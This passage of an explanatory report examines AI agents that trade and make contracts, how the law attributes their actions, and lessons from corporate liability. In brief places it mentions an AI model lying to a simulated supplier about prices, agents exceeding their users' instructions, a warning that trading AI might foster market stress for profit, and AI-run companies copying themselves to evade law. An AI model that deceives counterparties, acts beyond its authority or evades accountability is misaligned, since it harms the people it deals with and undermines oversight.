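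Trading US technology shares went no better. ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg article from May, reports that eight models entered four two-week contests with $10,000 each. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said models tend to mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. In one contest Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20, which had the best result of the series, made 158 under the same instructions.

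These results give no sign that losing money taught the models to trade better within two weeks. The main protection was the budget, which limited Nof1's loss to about $10,000 per model in each contest, however badly the model traded. Borrowing weakens that protection, and one of the contests encouraged it. A trader who uses $10,000 to control $100,000 of shares loses the whole stake if prices fall 10%, and may owe money if the broker can't sell in time.

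These contests are too short to show how well a model trades, and developers have since released stronger models. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made a profit in every contest, but luck alone could produce that result with several entrants and a few weeks of trading. The typical model made money in only two. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, expects people whose agents start to make money to keep quiet about it. Public contests would then be misleading because they would leave out the successful agents.

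The models also traded differently. According to Azhang, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini also bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily. This variety could make a crash less likely if investors used a mix of models. If most of them chose the same model and gave it similar instructions, their agents might all try to sell at once, and buyers could run out, as they did in 2010.

An agent that trades through a US stockbroker is subject to the broker's limits, but one that sends cryptocurrency from its own wallet may be limited only by its balance. It could easily make the Citigroup trader's mistake, because software records many tokens in tiny units, such as millionths of a dollar for the stablecoin USDC. If an agent means to send 4 cents, or 40,000 units, but enters 40,000 in a field that expects dollars, the wallet will send $40,000 if it has that much. The transfer would be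 final. Even trades on an exchange can be hard to undo. The cryptocurrency platform Quoine reversed a customer's trades that had been made at about 250 times the market rate, and it lost the resulting lawsuit, *Quoine v B2C2*.

Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The FCA's definition of algorithmic trading covers any program that decides matters such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. A language model that trades by itself fits this definition, so a UK firm using one would need the kind of effective limits and monitoring that Citigroup lacked. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act beyond what their users intended, and suggested that firms track and restrict what agents do.

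The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress, and then act to make such periods more likely. A cap on trading losses would not stop such a program, because the program would be making money.

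## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract?

Knight Capital had to pay for the shares its faulty program bought because the program's orders were legally Knight's own. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe money or be sued, and under the same principle the law attributes its contracts to the person or company using it. The people who wrote this rule had much simpler programs in mind.

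### The agent as a tool

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it, which describes Operator well. Under Section 14 (enacted, for example, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

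The drafters reasoned that a program is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. But in their 1999 commentary they wrote that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to reinterpret the definition if that happened.

The tool rule can hold a user to a purchase that they could have refused to honour if a human assistant had made it. Suppose the columnist had sent a human assistant to compare egg prices, and the assistant had bought some. The shop could hold the columnist to the sale only if the assistant had authority to buy or appeared to have it. Otherwise the assistant might have to pay. Operator has no money, so if the columnist didn't owe the $31, the shop would have nobody to collect from. A signed mandate would show what the columnist had authorised, but a shop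 has little reason to doubt an order from a logged-in customer.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, has adapted the rule to agents that their users neither build nor run. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the action, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

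The columnist could argue that the purpose was only to search. But UNCITRAL wants courts to judge the purpose objectively, and the columnist had started the agent, logged it in and received the eggs.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. Instacart had no reason to suspect that a $31 order was unwanted, so the sale would stand. If Operator had offered $1,319 for the same dozen eggs, the shop should have realised that something was wrong and could not have held the columnist to that price.

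Attribution only identifies the person behind an action. Other laws determine what that person owes and whether they can recover any of it from the agent's developer. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse breaking the law. An employer whose agent offered $10 an hour in San Francisco, as Claudius did, could not defend the wage by blaming the software.

Businesses can also settle these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for companies whose systems deal with each other.

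### Quoine v B2C2

A good contract would have helped in the dispute that the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost its price feed and stopped making offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for this error was off.

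Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining offers. By April 19, so few were left that Quoine's platform flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which a trading firm called B2C2 had offered.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if the offers ran out. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

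Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible. A risk notice on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore relied on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. Courts can also set a contract aside on slightly wider grounds of fairness. But nobody on either side knew about these trades until they were over.

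Four of the five judges decided that the programmer's knowledge should count. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such mistakes. Anything he learned before the trades would also have counted. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm in unusual conditions, and had not thought about forced purchases by borrowers. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but it had to seek damages because the trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, which had risen substantially in price.

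Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had largely answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

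Mance considered the majority's test almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or know that every trade at his price would be a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he argued that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

The majority's approach lets traders rely on completed trades, and an exchange that wants the power to cancel trades can include it in its terms. Mance answered that the law of mistake exists partly because people fail to plan for everything in their contracts. He would also have protected outsiders, such as someone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in good faith.

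### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The programmer test works only if somebody chose how the program would respond. Boonen picked the number 10, so a court could ask him why, but nobody picks a language model's individual responses. The developer trains the model and the user gives it instructions, but perhaps neither knows how it will react to an unusual price. Making the model deterministic would not give a court anyone to question about why it responded as it did. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

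Suppose a supplier's pricing agent misreads a spreadsheet and lists $1,200 coffee machines at $12. A café's purchasing agent writes in its notes that the price must be an error, then orders 40. Nobody at either business sees the order until morning, when the supplier discovers it has undercharged the café by $47,520.

| Approach | Whose view matters? | Can the supplier cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in Quoine | The people who programmed or ran the café's agent | Probably not, since none of them knew about the error or planned to exploit one |
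| Mance's dissent | A reasonable trader who knew the circumstances | Yes, unless cancelling would harm someone who has since bought the machines |
| UNCITRAL's article 8 | The café, including what it should have known | Probably, if the supplier could not reasonably have expected a $12 price |

Under the majority's test, the café's owner would benefit from not paying attention, but only up to a point, because the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. An owner who refused to read the agent's notes might lose the case, but one who was asleep probably would not.

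A court could instead treat the agent's notes as the owner's knowledge, much as courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. The notes would be unusually direct evidence, since people seldom write down that they are taking advantage of a mistake. But the rule would encourage businesses to choose agents that keep no notes. UNCITRAL considered a provision on states of mind but left the matter to judges. A draft Delaware law on AI-run companies would instead use presumptions about what an agent knew and intended.

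Mance's question seems better suited to AI agents because a court can answer it without finding a programmer or interpreting a model's reasoning. But it makes completed sales less certain. A seller that regretted a generous discount might falsely claim it was a malfunction, and judges would have to decide how strange a price must be before a buyer should notice.

Lies raise the same difficulty. Opus 5.5 told a simulated supplier that it was already paying $1.00 for a soda, although its records showed that this was false. In a real business, the supplier could attribute the statement to the company using the agent. Proving fraud would be harder, because fraud generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care.

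### Moffatt v Air Canada

Jake Moffatt, a Canadian traveller, won a negligence claim of this kind against Air Canada in 2024 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount later. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required people to apply before flying.

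Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

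The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier rulings about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also didn't treat the chatbot's promise as a contract, which would have bound the company however careful it had been. Under the tribunal's approach, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and owed nothing.

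The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool and its user as the person who had accessed Amazon. That reasoning helped Perplexity, which supplied the agent. Other lawsuits target the supplier instead of the user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. In a suit filed on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, California accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Neither case is about a purchase, but both concern when a company should be held responsible for AI that it built.

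### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law is mostly preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant winning with this argument and cited Moffatt as a failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill that September to clarify which defences remained. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

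Suppose a homeowner's AI agent hires a contractor to remove a tree but gives the wrong address, and the contractor cuts down a neighbour's oak. If the neighbour sues, the homeowner can't use the defence that the agent acted on its own, but can argue that the mistake was unforeseeable or that the contractor should have checked the address. The neighbour must still prove every part of the claim.

An agent's unpredictability could therefore be used again, this time to argue that the harm it caused was unforeseeable. That argument is easier to make the less anyone understands the agent. Blycha and colleagues respond that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have put users on notice. Their response is persuasive for familiar errors, such as an unwanted purchase, but would be less so for a harm that no agent had caused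 before.

### When attribution does not help

Attributing an agent's contracts to its user subjects the agent to market discipline, because the user pays for its mistakes and can restrict or replace it. But the user usually can't fix the underlying model, and a $31 loss is rarely worth suing the developer over. The developer will face pressure to fix the model only if enough dissatisfied customers leave or someone brings a larger claim.

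If nobody can find the user, even this pressure disappears. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal attribution gap". Current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified legal person and checking its authority whenever it acts. They have a reason to emphasise the gap because they are promoting their own design, but sellers paid through x402 already face it when they see only a wallet address.

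Identifying the user also helps little if the user can't pay. In Quoine, the platform sold roughly 3,000 bitcoin in the name of Pulsar, one of the two customers, which had about 13.5. The court held that the trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, neither of whom had enough bitcoin to cover them. B2C2 could still sue Quoine, which had credited B2C2's account and then reversed the credit. A business that trades directly with an agent's wallet may have no such company to sue.

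A company managed by an AI agent would meet the formal requirement, because the company is a legal person that others can sue, but it might own very little. The researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre want the law to require every company to have a known person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to play that role. If the person hired had no savings, the company's victims could sue that person but would have little to collect.

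## What has market discipline made corporations do, and what has it not?

The corporation is the long-standing example of an artificial legal person that needs income from trade to continue. It is an imperfect comparison for AI agents, because the people who make a corporation's decisions may have scruples or fear prison. But economists have decades of evidence on how market pressure affects corporations. Markets punish them heavily for deceiving investors, but there is little sign that markets punish them similarly for polluting.

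### Survival, takeovers and credit

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets can select profitable behaviour even if nobody in a firm knows why it is profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Drivers on the other roads soon run out of fuel, so an observer can predict where the remaining traffic will be without knowing how anyone chose a road. Similarly, firms that lose money close, while those that cover their costs survive and other firms imitate them.

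This kind of selection favours whatever is profitable. Honest firms will tend to survive if cheating drives customers away. But if factories can save money by dumping waste in a river without having to pay for the damage, those that dump will tend to outlast those that don't.

A large firm with savings can survive bad management for years, but a takeover can remove its managers sooner. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, described this pressure in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). Bad management lowers a firm's share price, which makes the firm cheap to buy. Suppose a firm's shares are worth $60 million in total but would be worth $100 million under better managers. An outsider who buys them all for $75 million and replaces the managers gains $25 million. So managers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to run the firm well even when no one has made a bid. But the bidder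 profits from a higher share price, so the threat of a takeover also discourages managers from spending money to prevent harm that the firm would never have to pay for.

Lenders can charge more interest, demand collateral or refuse to renew a loan if they doubt a firm will repay. Customers can stop buying, as in Klein and Leffler's theory. Both groups are mainly protecting themselves, and a bank whose loan is safe has little financial reason to care whether the borrower harms its neighbours.

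### Fraud and pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which the SEC or the Justice Department acted against a firm for misrepresenting its finances. Relative to the market, the firms' shares fell by an average of about 25% on the day of the first bad news, and by 38% in total over all the days when news of the misconduct came out.

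Part of this loss was only a correction, because false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the loss to this correction, 9% to fines and lawsuits, and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now deal with the firm on worse terms. For a firm worth $100 million, the average loss would be about $9 million from the correction, $3 million from legal penalties and $25 million from lost reputation. The reputational loss was larger for firms that relied more on unwritten promises, as Klein and Leffler would have predicted.

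Because the reputation figure is a remainder, it may include losses from other bad news that came out with the fraud, such as signs that the managers were incompetent. But the estimate leaves out any losses between the news days, and many of the firms left the stock exchange before their cases ended.

The sample also contains only firms that the authorities caught. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when it was exposed. If an inflated dollar is worth a full dollar to a firm that escapes detection, fraud pays on average when the chance of exposure is below about 25%. Nobody knows the real chance. There were about 40% as many enforcement actions as firms that corrected their past accounts, which suggests the risk was substantial, but neither figure includes undetected frauds.

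The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost share value when they broke environmental rules, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so reputation explained little of them. According to a summary of the study by Mirova, an asset manager, shares fell by 0.62% on average, while legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a violator's market value. The fall may have been smaller than the penalties because investors had already expected some of them. Shares fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of harm made no difference.

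| | Misleading investors | Breaking environmental rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the harm? | Investors and lenders | Neighbours and others who may never deal with the firm |
| Average fall in share value | 38% | 0.62% |
| Part of the fall attributed to reputation | About 67% | About 21%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the original result. In more recent cases, the average legal penalty was higher but share prices fell less, and there was again no significant reputational penalty.

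The contrast probably depends on who gets hurt. Markets punish harm to counterparties but mostly leave harm to third parties to the law. A lender who learns that a firm's accounts were false has good reason to doubt next year's accounts. A customer who learns that the firm poisoned a river has learned little about the quality of its products. The people who live along the river may not be its customers, in which case they have no business to take elsewhere.

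An average close to zero can hide a few firms that lost heavily, and some customers do care about harm to strangers. But if share prices mostly reflect expected fines and damages, market pressure on polluters is only as strong as the law, and the law has been erratic. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of why some violators paid much more than others.

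### DuPont's decision in 1984

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, a non-stick coating. By 1984, its staff knew that PFOA did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year, they learned it had entered the water supplies of communities near a DuPont plant. Executives met to consider giving up PFOA or installing equipment to reduce emissions, but they chose to do neither, and DuPont doubled production.

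Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed this choice from internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total at 1984 values. Without it, the pollution caused at least $369 million of harm, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people in the most exposed area.

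DuPont eventually agreed to pay more than $1 billion in fines and settlements, most of it decades later. The largest settlement was $670 million in 2017. An executive in 1984 could have covered that payment by setting aside about $31 million at that year's 9.8% interest rate. All the penalties together were worth about $100 million in 1984. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes financial sense only if the chance of paying it is above 19%.

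Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's executives thought the chance was that high. The victims won only after several unlikely events. Their lawyer had defended chemical companies and knew how to search tens of thousands of documents for a single mention of PFOA. A West Virginia court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then put settlement money into a study of 65,000 people, which helped establish the links between PFOA and disease.

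This argument may underestimate the risk that DuPont faced in 1984. A list of lucky events compiled in hindsight omits other ways the secret could have come out. The 19% figure also leaves out any loss of reputation. If the executives had feared losing another $100 million of business, in 1984 dollars, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of exposure above 9.5%.

But the executives had little reputation of their own at stake. When the news came out, they had already died or retired, or the press did not mention them. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails to deter harm that is delayed, widely spread and uncertain. They chose DuPont because it was a respected company that seemed unlikely to behave this way. We can't infer from one company how common such decisions are, but DuPont's good name and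 long future were not enough to prevent this one.

### When a firm cannot pay

DuPont could afford its settlements, but some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the claims against them in full. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm has no reason to fear the part of a claim that exceeds its assets. A firm with $30,000, for example, has no more to fear from a $100,000 claim than from a $30,000 one.

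Suppose a business has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and precautions costing $200,000 would cut the chance to 1%. The precautions would prevent an average of $400,000 of harm (4% of $10 million), twice what they cost. A firm with $10 million would take them because it would otherwise have to pay for that harm. A firm with $1 million would not, because it can lose only $1 million, so the precautions would save it just $40,000 on average. It would need $5 million at stake for the precautions to save it as much as they cost.

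The same firm, with its $1 million, may also enter a business that it should stay out of. Even with precautions, this business costs society an average of $300,000 a year: $200,000 for the precautions and $100,000 in remaining harm. The firm would skip the precautions and expect to lose $50,000 a year to accidents, so it would enter the business if it earned $60,000 a year before accident losses.

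These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so taking care removes the whole 5% risk of having to pay. A firm with slightly more than $4 million would then take care, but one with $1 million still would not.

The firm has little reason to buy insurance either. If it took no precautions, full cover would cost at least $500,000 a year, and the firm has only $1 million to protect. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

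### Walkovszky v Carlton

Owners can also make a firm judgment-proof on purpose by keeping little money in it. In the early 1960s, a New York taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation severely injured John Walkovszky. The company had two cabs and, apparently, the minimum insurance of $10,000 for each. According to Walkovszky, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which shared their finances, supplies, employees and garage. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally.

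Suppose each cab was worth $3,000 and Walkovszky had a claim for $100,000. A single company that owned all 20 cabs could have paid him $70,000 from the cabs and the insurance. Seon could have paid only $16,000, and probably less, because the cabs seem to have been mortgaged. The companies also held valuable taxi licences, but creditors could not seize them.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they put in. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, for example when they have used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (Fuld 1966), New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to pierce the veil on the facts Walkovszky had alleged. Fuld, writing for the majority, observed that the law lets people form a company for the very purpose of escaping personal liability. Thousands of drivers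 had each incorporated a single cab with minimum insurance, and he reasoned that if this was not fraud, it was not fraud for one owner to do it ten times.

After the ruling, Walkovszky could still try to show that the ten companies were really one business, which would let him collect from the assets of all ten, or file a more detailed complaint against Carlton. The majority said the legislature should raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

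Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income, although accidents were bound to happen with cabs on the road 24 hours a day. In his view, the legislature had set the $10,000 minimum to help the victims of drivers who had no money, not to protect owners who could afford more insurance. He would have held shareholders who took part in running such a company liable for accidents that its capital couldn't cover. He also cited *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), a New York Supreme Court case about owners who had divided their taxis among 150 companies.

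Keating's rule would have given owners a reason to insure their cabs properly, but it would have been harder to apply because judges would have had to decide how much capital each kind of business needs, usually after an accident had made the risk look obvious. The majority's rule is more predictable, but owners can easily plan around it, and an AI-run company that could copy itself might do so even more cheaply.

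### When parent companies became safer

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied whether companies take less care when the law protects their owners better. Many factories belong to subsidiaries, which are owned by a parent company. Superfund, a 1980 US law, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. When a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions made its parent pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere made the parent pay only if they could disregard the legal separation between the two companies, which is called piercing the corporate veil.

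In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent had to pay only if it had itself operated the polluting site or if the veil could be pierced. The ruling gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second, so Akey and Appel could compare how pollution changed in the two groups. They allowed for differences between parent companies and between chemicals, so a national trend in the use of one chemical, for example, should not have affected the result.

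Over the next five years, the newly protected factories increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% compared with the others. They also cut their efforts to make production cleaner, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. Production and employment showed no clear change, so the extra pollution apparently came from taking less care rather than making more goods. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory would predict. Shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% relative to the market around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have welcomed the prospect of more protection.

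The factories reported their own emissions, but audits have found the figures fairly accurate. Weaker enforcement may also explain part of the increase, since regulators had less reason to pursue a nearly bankrupt subsidiary once they could no longer pursue its parent.

An increase of 5% to 9% is noticeable but far from a collapse in standards. Another federal law still regulated how working factories handled waste, and a solvent subsidiary still had to pay for its own cleanups. But when a polluter fails, it can leave large sums unpaid. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of it.

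### The case for limited liability

Limited liability has survived for more than 150 years because it makes investing much safer. Someone who puts $1,000 into each of 50 companies risks only $50,000. Without limited liability, a disaster at any one of the companies could cost that person a house. Investors would have to watch the managers of every company they invested in, and their fellow shareholders too, because victims would look for the richest ones to sue. Many people would invest in only a few companies or none, and large, risky projects would struggle to raise money.

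Most of these benefits concern individual shareholders. Akey and Appel cite the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who noted that many of the benefits don't extend to parent companies. A parent usually knows what its subsidiary is doing and can choose the subsidiary's directors.

Limited liability is also easier to defend when the creditor is a lender than when it is an accident victim. A bank can charge a company more interest because the company's owners have limited liability, or ask the owners for a personal guarantee. A pedestrian hit by a company's taxi had no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

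Until the 1930s, shareholders of national banks in the United States had double liability, a compromise between limited and unlimited liability. Someone who held shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose the investment and owe up to $1,000 more. Some shareholders moved their shares into a holding company that had too little money to pay the extra amount. The Supreme Court made them pay anyway in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), because the arrangement would otherwise have defeated the purpose of the law.

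### Insurance, capital and personal duties

Compulsory insurance can restore a poor firm's incentive to take care, but only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In the $10 million example, an insurer that could check the precautions might charge $100,000 a year if the firm took them and $500,000 if it didn't. Even the firm with $1 million would then spend $200,000 on precautions to save $400,000 in premiums. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge the same either way, so a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance could then make matters worse, because an uninsured firm with $6 million would have paid for the precautions.

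In Shavell's example, an insurer can check whether a nuclear power plant has a certain safety device but may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. The amount of cover matters too. New York's $10,000 requirement guaranteed accident victims some compensation, but the owners of Carlton's companies apparently chose to buy no more than that.

Capital rules require a firm to have a minimum amount of money before it can do something dangerous. A $5 million minimum would give every firm in the example enough at stake to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out firms that ought to be in the business. A firm with $1 million might be willing to pay for precautions and for the $100,000 of harm expected each year, but the rule would exclude it. Most US states require little or no capital to form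 an ordinary company.

Safety regulation requires precautions even from firms that couldn't afford to pay damages. But regulators have to know what to require. The 1976 US law on toxic chemicals effectively presumed that existing chemicals such as PFOA were safe, and it relied on manufacturers to report evidence that they weren't. Shapira and Zingales propose letting private citizens, including employees, sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. They also propose that courts charge polluters interest from the date of the harm, at a rate as high as the polluter's own discount rate, so that delay no longer makes the penalty cheaper.

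Criminal law can deter managers who have no savings to lose, because they can still go to prison. Under a rule from the *Caremark* case of the 1990s, directors of companies registered in Delaware can also be personally liable for failing to oversee whether the company obeys the law. The reasoning is that lawbreaking exposes shareholders to large penalties. Karpoff and colleagues point out in their study of fraud that the measurable harm to shareholders would be much greater if it included lost reputation.

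By the same reasoning, a polluter's neighbours have less protection, because pollution costs shareholders little beyond the legal penalties. Shapira and Zingales want courts to strengthen directors' oversight duties so that bad news from a laboratory or factory reaches the board, which would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance later. These duties depend on a human director whom a court can hold responsible, and an AI-run company might not have one.

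## Could an AI agent run or own a company?

An AI agent can already run a company in practice, because the people in charge can follow its decisions, as Andon Labs mostly lets Luna run its shop. It is less clear whether the law would recognise an agent as a manager, or let a company exist with no human behind it. Since 2014, lawyers have been looking for ways that existing statutes might allow such companies. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws to create something close to them.

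### A company without members

The best-known route uses an American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the steps in 2014. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement requires the company to follow a particular program's decisions. The member then resigns, leaving a legal person that owns property and signs contracts as the program directs.

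Nobody would own this company, including the program, so no owner could dismiss the program, withdraw the company's money or close the business. Markets constrain most agents through a principal who can do these things, and this company would not have one.

A model statute that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern read the statute as letting the operating agreement override this rule, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed that reading. Bayern also suggested having two companies own each other. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

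Even if the law allows it, a memberless company would struggle to pass a US bank's identity checks. It could hold stablecoins instead.

### DAOs and the Ooki case

Some places have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. Wyoming made the DAO a kind of LLC in 2021. As passed, its law let founders choose management by algorithm, provided that someone could update the programs. The Marshall Islands, where many foreign businesses register, passed a DAO law in 2022. These organisations still have members, and their programs mostly carry out votes or apply fixed rules. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Delaware's proposal differs because it would let an AI agent serve as the manager.

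A DAO can break the law even if it never registers anywhere. The founders of bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money, handed control of the software to token holders in 2021. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. In 2022 the CFTC sued it for offering this kind of trading illegally. The agency delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In June 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close.

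Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the judgment is weaker authority than a contested ruling. The judge had told the agency to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and the agency served the two founders. An organisation with no token holders and only an AI agent in charge might have nobody to notify.

The people behind an unregistered DAO can also each owe all of its debts if a court treats it as a general partnership. In another 2023 case, a California court let victims of a theft from the same platform sue token holders on that basis. Registering a company avoids this risk, which is one reason people want a legal form for software.

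### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies. A state committee on AI proposed a new type of company there in June 2026. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls it an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

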